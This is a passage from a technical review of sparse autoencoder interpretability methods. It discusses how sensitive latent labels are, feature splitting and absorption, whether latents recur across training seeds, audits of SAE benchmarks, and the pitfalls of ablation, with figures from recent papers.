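*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that when a scorer predicted from a latent's label that the latent would be active, it was right 85 per cent of the time on average, but it found only 64 per cent of the cases in which the latent was active. The paper attributes this to the labels reflecting the top examples, often from one or a few languages, while the test also includes weaker activations. To someone using such a latent as a detector, the 36 per cent of cases that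 the scorer missed would look like false alarms, because the text didn't seem to fit the label.

The strongest examples also can't show which relevant passages fail to activate a component. If a component activates only on harmful requests, "harmful requests" looks like a perfect label, even though the component may miss most harmful requests. Detection scoring rarely exposes this because the inactive passages it uses are typically random text, which seldom fits a narrow label.

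SAE training can favour latents that stay inactive on some of the text that fits their labels. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, describe a known problem called feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one latent for mathematics and another for algebra. On a passage about algebra, the algebra latent can also supply the general mathematical part of the activation, which allows the mathematics latent to stay at zero. The training loss favours this because fewer latents are active. The mathematics latent then looks coherent from its examples but doesn't activate on algebra.

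### Measuring sensitivity

Sensitivity is the share of inputs fitting a component's label that activate the component. It is hard to measure because the label used to find those inputs may itself be wrong. Tian and colleagues avoided using the label. They collected 15 short passages that activated a latent, asked GPT-4.1 mini to write ten more of the same kind, and counted how many of the new ones activated the latent. In early trials, they included automated labels in the request, and the new passages activated the latent less often. They think this was because the labels were sometimes too general.

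They looked most closely at an SAE with a million latents, trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled latents, 2,061 met the requirements of the sensitivity test, and most of those had high sensitivity. However, of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard test, 82 (about 6 per cent) were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 (about 2 per cent) on no more than a fifth. Poor sensitivity was therefore unusual among latents with high label scores, but a high score didn't rule it out. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.24.

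The researchers checked whether the new passages had failed to activate a latent because they were bad imitations. Raters, including at least one of the researchers, compared 62 failed passages with genuine examples for the same latent, without knowing where each passage came from. They judged 79 per cent of the failed passages indistinguishable from the genuine examples, compared with 83 per cent of the genuine examples themselves. The sample is small, but it makes bad imitation an unlikely explanation for most of the failures.

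The results probably make SAE latents look better than they generally are. A latent qualified only if it had 15 examples in two million tokens, which excludes any that are active less than about once in 133,000 tokens. It also had to stay active on at least 90 per cent of its examples after the researchers cut them to ten tokens on either side, which excludes many latents that depend on longer context. A latent for a rare and complicated behaviour could easily fail both requirements. The test also requires only passages just like the known examples, whereas a label such as "harmful requests" covers many that look quite different.

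Average sensitivity was lower for larger dictionaries. It was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents on this layer, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. This is awkward because people use large dictionaries in the hope of finding narrow, specific latents.

### Rewriting the text without changing its meaning

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) started from existing texts instead of imitations. They had GPT-4o paraphrase each text, then reviewed the paraphrases to make sure the meaning was preserved. They defined a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on a paraphrase, given that it was active on the original.

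In TopK SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 small, rarely active latents had a sensitivity of 0.650 when the SAE had 3,072 latents with up to 32 active at once, and 0.585 when it had 12,288 latents with up to 128 active. The sensitivity of common latents, those active at least half the time, fell less, from 0.998 to 0.956.

To find the cause, the researchers separately varied the dictionary size and K, the number of latents allowed to be active. Dictionary size made almost no difference, but raising K from 32 to 64 and then 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare latents from 0.645 to 0.591 and then 0.497. With a larger K, more latents have nearly the same score around the cut-off below which the SAE sets them to zero, so a slight change of wording can push one below it. On the paraphrase, 94 per cent of the active latents closest to the cut-off became inactive, compared with fewer than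 1 per cent of those furthest above it.

The researchers then added a training term that, on the paraphrase, keeps the latents that were active on the original text ranked above their closest competitors. On 1,712 new pairs of texts, it raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no increase in reconstruction error. A rare latent still failed to activate on nearly half of the paraphrases. Sensitivity also varies a lot between models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, rare latents had a sensitivity of 0.929 without the term and 0.946 with it. On Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 0.647 and 0.639, so the term didn't help.

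A latent can stop firing in this test without having failed. One of the paraphrases replaces "favorite color" with "most cherished color", which should turn off a latent for the word "favorite" but not one for people's preferences. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether the latents that drop out represent lost concepts. They also trained the SAE on single tokens but tested it on activations averaged over all the tokens in a text, so their figures don't directly show how often a latent would miss a word or phrase in ordinary use.

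Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity falls as the dictionary grows and rises when more latents may be active, whereas Huang and colleagues found that dictionary size had no effect and that allowing more active latents lowered it. The difference might come from the type of SAE, from how the results were averaged, or from Huang and colleagues looking at rare latents separately. Until the difference is explained, an SAE's settings are a poor guide to the sensitivity of any one latent, and it is safer to measure that latent directly.

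### Rare concepts and false alarms

Sensitivity measures only how a component behaves on inputs that have the concept. When the concept is rare, the component's behaviour on other inputs can matter more. Suppose a concept occurs in 1 token in 1,000, and a component labelled with it is active on 60 per cent of those tokens and 1 per cent of the others. Only about 6 per cent of the tokens on which the component is active would then have the concept.

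This component looks decent on a balanced test of 1,000 tokens with the concept and 1,000 without it. It is right on 600 of the tokens with the concept and 990 of those without it, so its accuracy is 79.5 per cent. Of its 610 activations, 600 are correct, so its precision (the share of activations that are correct) is above 98 per cent.

In a million tokens of ordinary text, only 1,000 have the concept, and the component is active on 600 of them. But it is also active on 1 per cent of the other 999,000, which is 9,990 tokens. Its precision is

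600 / (600 + 9,990) ≈ 5.7%

so about 17 of every 18 activations are false alarms. The component is the same as before, and only the mix of inputs has changed. In general, if the concept occurs at rate π, the component's sensitivity is s and its false alarm rate is a, then

precision = sπ / (sπ + a(1 − π))

For half of the activations to be correct in this example, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.06 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident of a rate that low, one would need to test about 5,000 tokens without the concept and find no false alarms. Ten random passages per component contain far fewer tokens than that.

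Accuracy on ordinary text is no better a guide. The component's accuracy on the million tokens is about 99 per cent, but a component that was never active would score 99.9 per cent. Counting only strong activations would remove some of the false alarms but would also miss more of the real cases. Judging whole documents instead of tokens can make the problem worse, since a document of 1,000 tokens without the concept would contain ten false alarms on average.

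### What a label has to get right for each use

A label used for detection needs high precision on text where the concept occurs at its natural rate. The precision required depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person reviews each alarm, 18 alarms per real case may be acceptable for a serious matter, but a system that blocks users automatically would need far higher precision. The measurement has to use ordinary, unselected text or correct for the mix of examples with the formula above.

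Whether an inactive component can rule out a concept depends on the component's sensitivity. In the example, the component misses 40 per cent of real cases, so finding it inactive on a token only lowers the chance that the concept is present from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,500. To be 95 per cent confident that a component misses no more than 1 per cent of cases, one would need to test it on about 300 cases and find it active on all of them. Those cases need to come from outside the component's own examples and should include paraphrases, other languages and any disguises a user might try. Such a collection may not exist for a behaviour nobody has yet observed.

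For editing, the label has to predict what changes in the output when someone alters the component, and what stays the same. Describing accurately when the component is active is not enough. Sensitivity also matters if the aim is to remove a behaviour completely, because deleting a component that is active in only 60 per cent of the cases where the behaviour occurs leaves the other 40 per cent unchanged.

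## Are the components in the model, or made by the method?

A label can accurately describe a component that isn't a separate part of the model. The component may be an artefact of the decomposition method's training objective or random starting values. Label scores don't reveal this, as Heap and colleagues showed with SAEs trained on random networks. Nobody has a list of a language model's true components to check against, so researchers rely on indirect tests. They repeat a decomposition to see whether the same components appear again, or compare a trained dictionary with a partly random one.

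### Splitting and absorption

The SAE loss adds λ for each active latent, and nothing in it requires a latent to match anything the model uses. Suppose a model represents each person in a text by adding one of ten occupation directions to one of two gender directions. An SAE with 12 latents, one for each direction, can reconstruct every such activation exactly with two active latents, so its loss is 2λ. An SAE with 20 latents, one for each combination (such as "female nurse" or "male professor"), can also reconstruct every activation exactly, but with only one active latent, so its loss is λ. Minimising the loss would therefore favour the 20 latents, although the model has no separate component for female nurses.

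This is feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace one broad latent as the dictionary grows. All 20 latents would get accurate labels. But to remove the model's "female" direction, someone would now have to find ten latents instead of one, and missing any would leave part of the direction in place.

Braun and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, an SAE or transcoder could have one latent for every training example. It would then have memorised the data without finding any general pattern. They saw milder splitting in transcoders on their four-layer model. When they enlarged the dictionary from about 4,000 to 32,000 latents, the number in use grew almost in proportion. The new latents could have been concepts that the small dictionary had no room for, so the researchers also compared the latents' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point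 the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the small per-layer transcoder, 57 per cent of latents had a similarity above 0.5 with more than one latent in the large one, which suggests a good deal of splitting.

Absorption, which makes a latent for mathematics stay inactive on algebra, comes from the same reduction in the sparsity penalty. If a "princess" latent includes the direction for female people, the SAE reduces its penalty by λ by leaving the general "female people" latent at zero. Unlike in splitting, the general latent remains, but removing it would not affect the gender of "princess".

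### Do two runs find the same latents?

An SAE starts from random numbers, which a seed determines. If its latents were simply parts of the model, changing the seed should make little difference to them. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seed. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one and counted a match as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7. For SAEs trained on the Pile, 54 per cent of latents were shared for GPT-2 small, 39 per cent for Gemma 2B, 22 per cent for a Llama model with three billion parameters and 11 per cent for one with eight billion.

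The researchers had suspected that the instability came from training SAEs on text unfamiliar to the model, so they trained SAEs on text that each model had generated itself. This didn't help. The share was slightly lower than with the Pile for all five models compared.

Some agreement between runs remains in larger models. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report that more than 56 per cent of latents recurred for the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Their test was easier to pass because several latents could match the same partner, and they also trained on different text. They cite Paulo and Belrose's earlier finding that 30 per cent of latents were shared for a closely related Llama model. The rate depends a lot on the set-up, but in all of these experiments a second run doesn't find a large share of the latents.

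### The most important latents can be the least stable

In GPT-2, the most important latents were less stable across runs than latents chosen at random. Delisle and Tan removed latents one at a time from the SAE's reconstruction and ranked them by how much the model's loss rose. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

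They trace the problem to massive activations, extremely large values that many language models produce in a few dimensions and at a few positions. In the middle layers of the models they studied, between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance in the activations lay along a single direction because of these values. An SAE has to rebuild that direction, but can do so in many ways. In two dimensions, for example, the vector (10, 0) could come from one latent that points along the first axis, or from two slanted ones:

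(10, 0) = 5 × (1, 1) + 5 × (1, −1)

Both versions are exact. A TopK SAE limits how many latents are active but doesn't penalise their size, so training doesn't favour the single latent over a slanted set that stays within the limit. Each seed leads to a different slanted set.

The example also shows why these latents look important. Removing the first slanted latent leaves (5, −5), which has a value of −5 on an axis where the original had zero, because the two latents no longer cancel there. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent that lay outside the dominant direction, the loss in four models rose by 88 to 100 per cent of the increase from removing the whole latent. Much of the apparent importance therefore came from how the SAE had divided the signal. This is a reason to ask whether any ablation result carries over to another seed.

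The problem is fairly simple to fix. Adding a penalty on the total size of the latents raised sharing among GPT-2's top 50 latents from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent. Subtracting the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised it to between 73 and 99.5 per cent in the affected models. Two Gemma models, where one direction dominated less, never had the problem. But sharing across the whole dictionary stayed between 44 and 68 per cent after the correction, so massive activations explain only the unstable latents at the top of the ranking.

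They also distort the standard measure of reconstruction, the share of variance explained. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the variance, but almost all of the variance lay along the dominant direction. The SAEs left 33 per cent of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

### Does more training data help?

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference even at 5 million tokens, but many latents did not closely match those in the reference. In a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2 per cent of latents matched closely after 5 million tokens, 17 per cent after 25 million and 29 per cent after 50 million. (BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of activations, not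 for each activation.) With an older SAE design, the share rose from 28 to 47 per cent.

The criterion was strict, since both the encoder and decoder directions had to agree. But loosely matched latents were often about different things. In one pair with moderate similarity, the small run's latent was labelled as medical topics, especially cancer, and the reference's as mathematical expressions and code.

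More data therefore makes latents more reproducible, but the experiment doesn't establish by how much, because it compares each small run with one large run, not two large runs with each other. In two of the three published examples, matching latents also have the same index number in both SAEs. This would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random values. If they did, runs with different starting values would probably agree less.

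Ghosh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a run on part of the data will agree with a run on all of it, but only if training finds the best solution and the loss has a single best set of latents. If several sets are equally good, more data won't determine which one a run finds. If the wrong set has the lowest loss, more data won't correct that either. In their experiments, absorption did not reliably fall with more data, and the SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption than the reference.

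### Known features and random dictionaries

The most direct test is to build artificial activations from known features and see whether an SAE finds those features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did this by drawing 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and adding up about 20 of them at a time. It then trained four types of SAE on these activations, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at once, so that the settings matched the data.

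In the more realistic version of the test, some features occurred in about 1 activation in 16 and others in only 1 in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and TopK recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent ones, which account for most of the variance.

In a simpler version, where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. BatchTopK found close matches for only 3 of the 3,200, yet still explained about 67 per cent of the variance. Because one design solved the simpler problem almost perfectly, it is hard to blame sparse autoencoders in general. But the results show that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well while finding almost none of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues expect recovery to be harder with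 real features, which are often correlated, unlike the ones in this test.

For real models, where the true features are unknown, they compared ordinary SAEs with versions that could learn less. One version had fixed random decoder directions, so training could determine only when each latent was active. Another had a fixed random encoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

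The soft-frozen SAEs did nearly as well as the ordinary ones on Gemma-2-2B. In one comparison, they explained 79 per cent of the variance, while the ordinary SAEs explained 85 per cent. Their average label score was 0.88, against 0.90 for the ordinary SAEs. The researchers tested causal editing by copying latent values from one word to another. Copying from "Tokyo" to "Paris", for example, should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. With the larger numbers of active latents, ordinary BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74, and the soft-frozen version scored the same or higher.

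However, "soft-frozen" directions are far from random. A vector of length 1 with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a perpendicular part of length 0.6, and training determines where that part points. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a perpendicular part of 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse, explaining around 60 per cent of the variance and scoring 0.57 to 0.63 on editing.

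Even so, those scores are high for dictionaries that are half random. About 30 per cent of the latents with a fixed random encoder had label scores above 0.7, and the frozen versions came close to ordinary SAEs on a benchmark for classifiers. A respectable score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own components. Korznikov and colleagues recommend reporting how far the score exceeds that of a frozen dictionary, which would be more informative. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the method.

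### Does VPD avoid splitting?

VPD requires the output to stay right whichever unimportant subcomponents are left in. This rules out a lookup table of the training data and should also prevent splitting. Suppose a model uses one mechanism on 100 texts, and a decomposition replaces it with 100 specialised copies, each counted as important on only one text. On each text, an adversary may leave in the other 99 copies and remove Δ. The copies then push the output much too far, or in the wrong direction, and the loss rises.

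The condition also means that if one set of subcomponents explains the output on one text and a different set explains it on another, the two sets combined should still work for both texts. Braun and colleagues hope to use this to build up from explanations of single sentences to an explanation of the whole model.

To test for splitting, they ran VPD on the four-layer model with the number of available subcomponents set from half to four times that of the main decomposition (roughly 19,000 to 156,000). The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. (This count includes only subcomponents active at least once in a million tokens. The figure of about 10,000 for the main decomposition uses a different rule.) The stable count is good evidence against splitting, especially since VPD's frequency term somewhat favours splitting.

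Two runs of VPD that find the same number of components may not find the same ones. When Braun and colleagues repeated VPD with a different seed, the best matches between runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for the output vectors u and 0.52 for the input vectors v. Transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81 when per-layer and 0.61 when cross-layer. Transcoders trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, reached only 0.44 and 0.35 respectively. On this measure, VPD is more reproducible than these transcoders but less reproducible than ordinary ones.

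That also weakens their evidence about splitting. Only 2.7 per cent of subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57 per cent for transcoders. If VPD's subcomponents seldom match those of another run, few will have two matches, whether or not splitting occurs.

The argument against lookup tables also holds only as far as the decomposition meets its condition. After 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40, and the output no longer resembled the original. Braun and colleagues don't think perfect robustness would be desirable, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference that never matter in practice, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. They report the same flat count in every model they have decomposed, but those are toy models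 and small language models, the largest with 67 million parameters.

### Can benchmarks tell a good SAE from a bad one?

Better methods would help only if researchers could recognise them. Chanin audited six measures from SAEBench and concluded that researchers should not judge SAEs by two of them, both of which involve removing latents. Spurious correlation removal tests whether ablation can take an unwanted clue, such as gender, out of a biased classifier. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether removing the latents for one class damages that class's probe more than the others. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as the SAEs trained for longer, although training should improve an SAE. On synthetic data with known features, spurious correlation removal could give worse SAEs higher scores.

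The most reliable benchmark, a classification test called sae-probes, uses 113 datasets, up from five in the older version. But it was difficult to separate variants of the same design even with this test. Chanin trained four variants with three seeds each. Of 34 measures, only seven could distinguish differences between the variants from chance differences between runs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. This is a problem because reconstruction scores were respectable in the synthetic experiment even though most SAEs missed over 90 per cent of the features.

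The audit also affects how much weight to give other studies. Ghosh and colleagues found that extra data made little difference to targeted probe perturbation, but this may be due more to the measure than to the SAEs. Their absorption result is based on a measure that Chanin did not audit.

A proposal in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) replaces the score with a guarantee. At one layer, the researchers substitute the SAE's reconstruction for the model's activation and measure the loss on new text. They also collect a pool of latents from separate calibration text. Their certificate is an upper limit on the original model's loss:

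L_model ≤ L_SAE + gap + B × η

L_SAE is the loss when the SAE may use only latents from the pool. The gap is the average difference between the loss with the original activation and the loss with the full reconstruction. B is the largest difference in loss possible under their definition, and η is the chance that a new text needs a latent outside the pool. The full version adds a margin to account for the limited number of test texts.

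Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that measuring the model's loss directly would give a tighter bound. Their indirect bound is useful because it will be low only if the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions. They count the bound as informative if it is below the loss of a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary, which it was for GPT-2 small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B.

A uniform guess is a very weak baseline, though. Guessing uniformly over a vocabulary the size of the four-layer model's gives a loss of about 10.8, while that model's own loss is 2.71. Suppose an SAE raised the loss to 6.5. The gap would be about 3.8, and with enough test text and a complete pool the limit would be about 10.3, so this SAE could pass despite ruining most of the model's predictions. The certificate also doesn't cover what individual latents mean or cause, which Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal explicitly leave out,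 so an SAE full of split and absorbed latents could pass if it reconstructed well.

### Does a dictionary have to be unique?

Braun and colleagues suggest that there may be no single correct set of components, because a network could have many equally faithful descriptions. If so, two runs of a decomposition method can find different components without either being wrong, just as two maps with differently tilted grids can describe the same town.

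Some evidence supports this view. According to Delisle and Tan, a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues found that single latents often fail to recur between runs, but the spaces they span mostly do recur. For example, two latents from one run may lie in the same plane as two different latents from another. The latents that did recur also carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. This fits Delisle and Tan's own rankings, which put reproducible latents at the top once massive activations are set aside.

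For many tasks, that would be enough. Someone removing gender from a classifier, as Marks and colleagues did, needs a set of latents that covers gender well, and can check the result on balanced data. It doesn't matter if another seed gives a different set, as long as that set works equally well. A partial dictionary can also be enough if the missing parts don't matter for the task.

Labels are attached to single latents, not to the plane they span. If a second run tilts the axes within that plane, the labels change, and a reviewer may see "medical topics" in one run and something else in the other. One dictionary is therefore not enough to support a claim that a model has, or lacks, a separate component for some concept. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking reproducibility whenever individual latents are the object of study. Training a second SAE with a new seed is an easy way to do this,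 and it would expose many of the unstable latents. It would miss some artefacts, because the training objective encourages splitting and absorption in every run, and two runs can produce the same artefact.

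## What does removing a component show?

Even if a component has a good label and reappears with every new seed, the model may not use it. Ablation is a more direct test of whether it does, but the result depends on what replaces the component and on how the other components behave without it.

### Subtracting a latent

An SAE writes an activation x as a sum of latents' contributions plus the reconstruction error ε. To remove latent i, a researcher subtracts its contribution,

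x′ = x − fᵢ(x)dᵢ

and runs the later layers on x′. If the latent has the value 5, the model loses 5 times the latent's direction and keeps everything else, including ε.

It may seem simpler to set the latent to zero inside the SAE and give the model the decoder's output. But that output is

x̂ − fᵢ(x)dᵢ = x − ε − fᵢ(x)dᵢ

so the model loses ε as well. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10 in the original model, 8 when x̂ replaces x, and 7.9 when the latent is also zero. (These numbers are invented.) The latent is responsible for a drop of 0.1, but a comparison with the original model would blame it for a drop of 2.1.

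One way to avoid this mistake is to compare the ablated model with a model that already runs on x̂. The other is to keep ε, as *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) and *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) do. The two methods can give different results because later layers are nonlinear. For example, a latent may matter more in a model that has already lost ε. Keeping ε measures the latent's effect in the model people use, but it also keeps any part of the concept that the SAE failed to capture, so a small effect may only mean that ε still carries that part.

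### Zero, the mean or another input's value

Ablation doesn't have to set the latent to zero. With a replacement value r, the formula becomes

x′ = x + (r − fᵢ(x))dᵢ

The usual choices for r are zero, the latent's average value and its value on a different input.

Setting r to zero assumes that zero means "absent". This assumption fits most latents, which are zero on most text, better than it fits neurons and attention heads. Suppose a component always has a value between 9 and 11. Later layers may have adapted to a constant of about 10, and the model has never run without it. If zero ablation ruins the output, that may show only that later layers depend on the constant, not that they use the variation around it.

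Mean ablation replaces a component's value with its average, which removes the variation but keeps the constant part. This assumes that the average is a neutral value, which is false for a component that is 0 half the time and 10 the other half, because its average of 5 never normally occurs. The choice between mean and zero ablation hardly matters for rarely active latents, because their average is close to zero. A latent that is 5 on one token in 1,000 and 0 on the rest has an average of 0.005.

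A value from another input is one that the model does produce, but the result depends on which input the researcher picks. To test for gender, the other input should be a biography that differs in gender and little else. If both biographies have the same gender, nothing will change. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) draws the other input from the model's pretraining text, so it is usually unrelated. This tests what happens when a component carries information about the wrong text.

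Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three choices on one scale. They use pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true. If a component has the value a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m, then replacing a with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

The dose is 1 when nothing changes, 0 at the midpoint and −1 when the component takes its partner's value. Suppose a is 8, a′ is 2 and the component's average over all text is 6. Mean ablation then gives a dose of 0.33, moving the component only a third of the way to its partner's value. Zero ablation gives −1.67, moving it well past that value. Two researchers could both report that they had ablated this component after setting it to very different values.

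The VPD paper, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, points out that VPD doesn't need a replacement value for the activations because it removes pieces of the weights. Multiplying a subcomponent by zero still sets its contribution to zero, but VPD's training also requires partial removals to be harmless, so the results depend less on the choice of zero.

### Redundancy and cancellation

An ablation can be misleading even with a good replacement value and only two components. In the table, y is the output and a and b are the components' contributions. On the left, y is the maximum of a and b, which are equal. On the right, a and b have opposite signs and add up to zero.

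| Removed | y = max(a, b), with a = b = 5 | y = a + b, with a = 5 and b = −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0 |
| a | 5 | −5 |
| b | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

When two components are redundant, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, but removing both changes it completely. Someone who tests them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Testing only the pair can also mislead. If the components cancel each other, removing both has no effect, so they appear to do nothing even though removing either one shifts the output by 5.

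The size of an effect also doesn't measure a component's share of the output. If the output y is the minimum of two components' contributions, and each contributes 5, then y is 5. Removing either component sets its contribution to 0 and reduces y to 0. Each removal therefore has an effect of 5, and the two effects add up to 10, twice the original output.

If ablating a single component changes the output, then for that input the output depended on the component, given that the rest of the model was left intact. Provided the replacement value is reasonable, this is good evidence that the model uses the component on that input. It doesn't prove that the component is sufficient for the behaviour, that it plays the same role on other inputs, or that its label correctly explains why the output changed. If the output stays the same, the rest of the model could produce it without the component.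 The component might be unused, or another might do the same job.

Telling these apart requires ablating components in combination, which soon becomes impractical. VPD counts 205 subcomponents as active at a typical position in the four-layer model. These form 20,910 pairs and far too many larger groups to test.

### Compensation by later layers

A component can also appear less important than it is because later layers compensate for its removal, an effect called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes an early case, in which removing one attention layer made a later one contribute more to the output and partly make up for the loss. This happened in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, so self-repair does not require dropout.

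To measure self-repair, researchers compare a component's direct effect, meaning what it adds to a logit without going through later layers, with the drop in that logit when they remove it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* gives the example of an attention head with a direct effect of 0.5. If removing the head lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for

−0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

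The result can also be negative. If removing a helpful head lowers the output by more than the head's direct effect, later components are working worse without it. The paper calls this breakage.

Ahmad and colleagues argue for a simpler explanation of self-repair than spare components that switch on when another is removed. Suppose one component adds 5 to a logit and a later one always subtracts 60 per cent of whatever the first adds, leaving a net contribution of 2. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 2 rather than 5. By the formula above, self-repair is 3, although no component switched on.

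To test this, the researchers asked four language models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers adjusted these neurons in a series of doses and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the answer. The contributions changed roughly in a straight line with the dose, whereas an emergency backup's contribution would stay flat until the signal was lost and then rise. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components, of which 52 opposed the main neurons and 16 reinforced them. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at two further doses fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

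This is good evidence against emergency backups in these cases, but it covers mainly one task. The components studied were chosen because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so opposing components may be less common elsewhere. The relationship was also linear only within the main neurons' normal range of values.

The drop after an ablation measures the effect of removing a component, but it can be a poor measure of how much the component was contributing.

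### Do the effects of single latents add up?

Marks and colleagues removed 55 components at once from their biography classifier. The effect of such a removal may differ from the sum of the effects measured by removing each component separately. The SAE's decoder adds its latents together, but the response of later layers need not be additive.

Ma and colleagues tested this on Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, using one SAE layer in each for the main comparison. They measured six behaviours, including subject–verb agreement, recall of facts and the choice of pronoun in a biography. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one position, removed 384 random combinations of them and recorded the output after each removal. They fitted an additive model, with one number per latent, to 256 of the combinations and tested it on the other 128.

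The additive model worked well, typically leaving only 1.5 to 8.2 per cent of the variation in the output unexplained in the 18 pairings of model and behaviour. However, it incorrectly predicted whether a removal would raise or lower the output in 5 to 13 per cent of cases. Adding a term for every pair of latents improved the predictions in all 18 pairings, raising the average rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs from 0.978 to 0.996.

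Effects were much less additive in earlier layers. At the earliest layers tested in these three models, between 11 and 32 per cent of the variation was unexplained. More nonlinear computation remains after an early layer, so latents have more opportunities to interact.

The researchers also replaced each set of 16 latents with 16 randomly rotated directions that covered the same space and had the same total. The latents' effects were closer to additive than those of the rotated directions in all 18 comparisons. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the unexplained variation was 2 per cent with latents and 12 per cent with rotated directions. This is some evidence that SAE latents are more than an arbitrary choice of axes, even if another seed would give different ones.

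But a good additive fit doesn't mean that one can ablate latents one by one in the intact model and add up the results. Each number in the fit is a latent's average effect over many cases where about half of the other latents are missing. In the redundant example above, the best additive fit gives each component an effect of 2.5 and explains two thirds of the variation, although removing either one alone has no effect. The fit in the experiment left far less than a third of the variation unexplained, so complete redundancy can't have been common among the 16 latents. It could still exist between those latents and others that the researchers left in place, or between different positions in the text.

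The effects of larger interventions were less additive. Ma and colleagues took 16 latents that earlier work had used for steering, from different layers of Llama-3.1 8B. They added the latents' directions in 1,024 combinations and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. The additive model left 64 per cent of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and including terms for pairs of latents reduced this only to 39 per cent.

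### Well-labelled latents that hardly matter

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) studies an image classifier that sorts photographs into 70 families of aircraft with 92.2 per cent accuracy. Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on the classifier's final feature stage, which has 49 positions per image. He then picked eight latents with recognisable themes, such as landing gear, cockpits and fuselage windows. For each latent, he used the 50 image patches that activated it most.

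Sharma compared each ablation with a model that already ran on the SAE's reconstruction. Setting a chosen latent to zero at all 49 positions lowered the logit of the correct aircraft by 0.098 on average but never changed the predicted aircraft. Removing a random latent had almost no effect, so the chosen latents carried some relevant information, but very little.

Blurring part of the image had a much larger effect. When Sharma blurred the patch that activated the latent, along with the neighbouring patches, the correct logit fell by 4.5 and the prediction changed in 22 per cent of cases. Blurring a random region of the same size lowered the logit by 1.1 and changed 4.5 per cent of predictions. So the latents did identify parts of the image that mattered to the prediction, but no single latent held much of the evidence from those parts.

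Self-repair is an unlikely explanation, because after this stage the network only averages over the positions and applies its classifier. More likely, many latents each carry a small part of the evidence. Blurring the landing gear removes everything the network could use from that region, whereas removing the "landing gear" latent leaves other latents that respond to the same region. The choice of images probably also kept the effects small, since photographs that strongly activate a latent for one type of aircraft tend to be easy cases. The results show that removing a latent can have no noticeable effect even when it has a clear label and striking examples, but eight hand-picked latents in one classifier can't show how common this is.

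### Choosing latents by their activity

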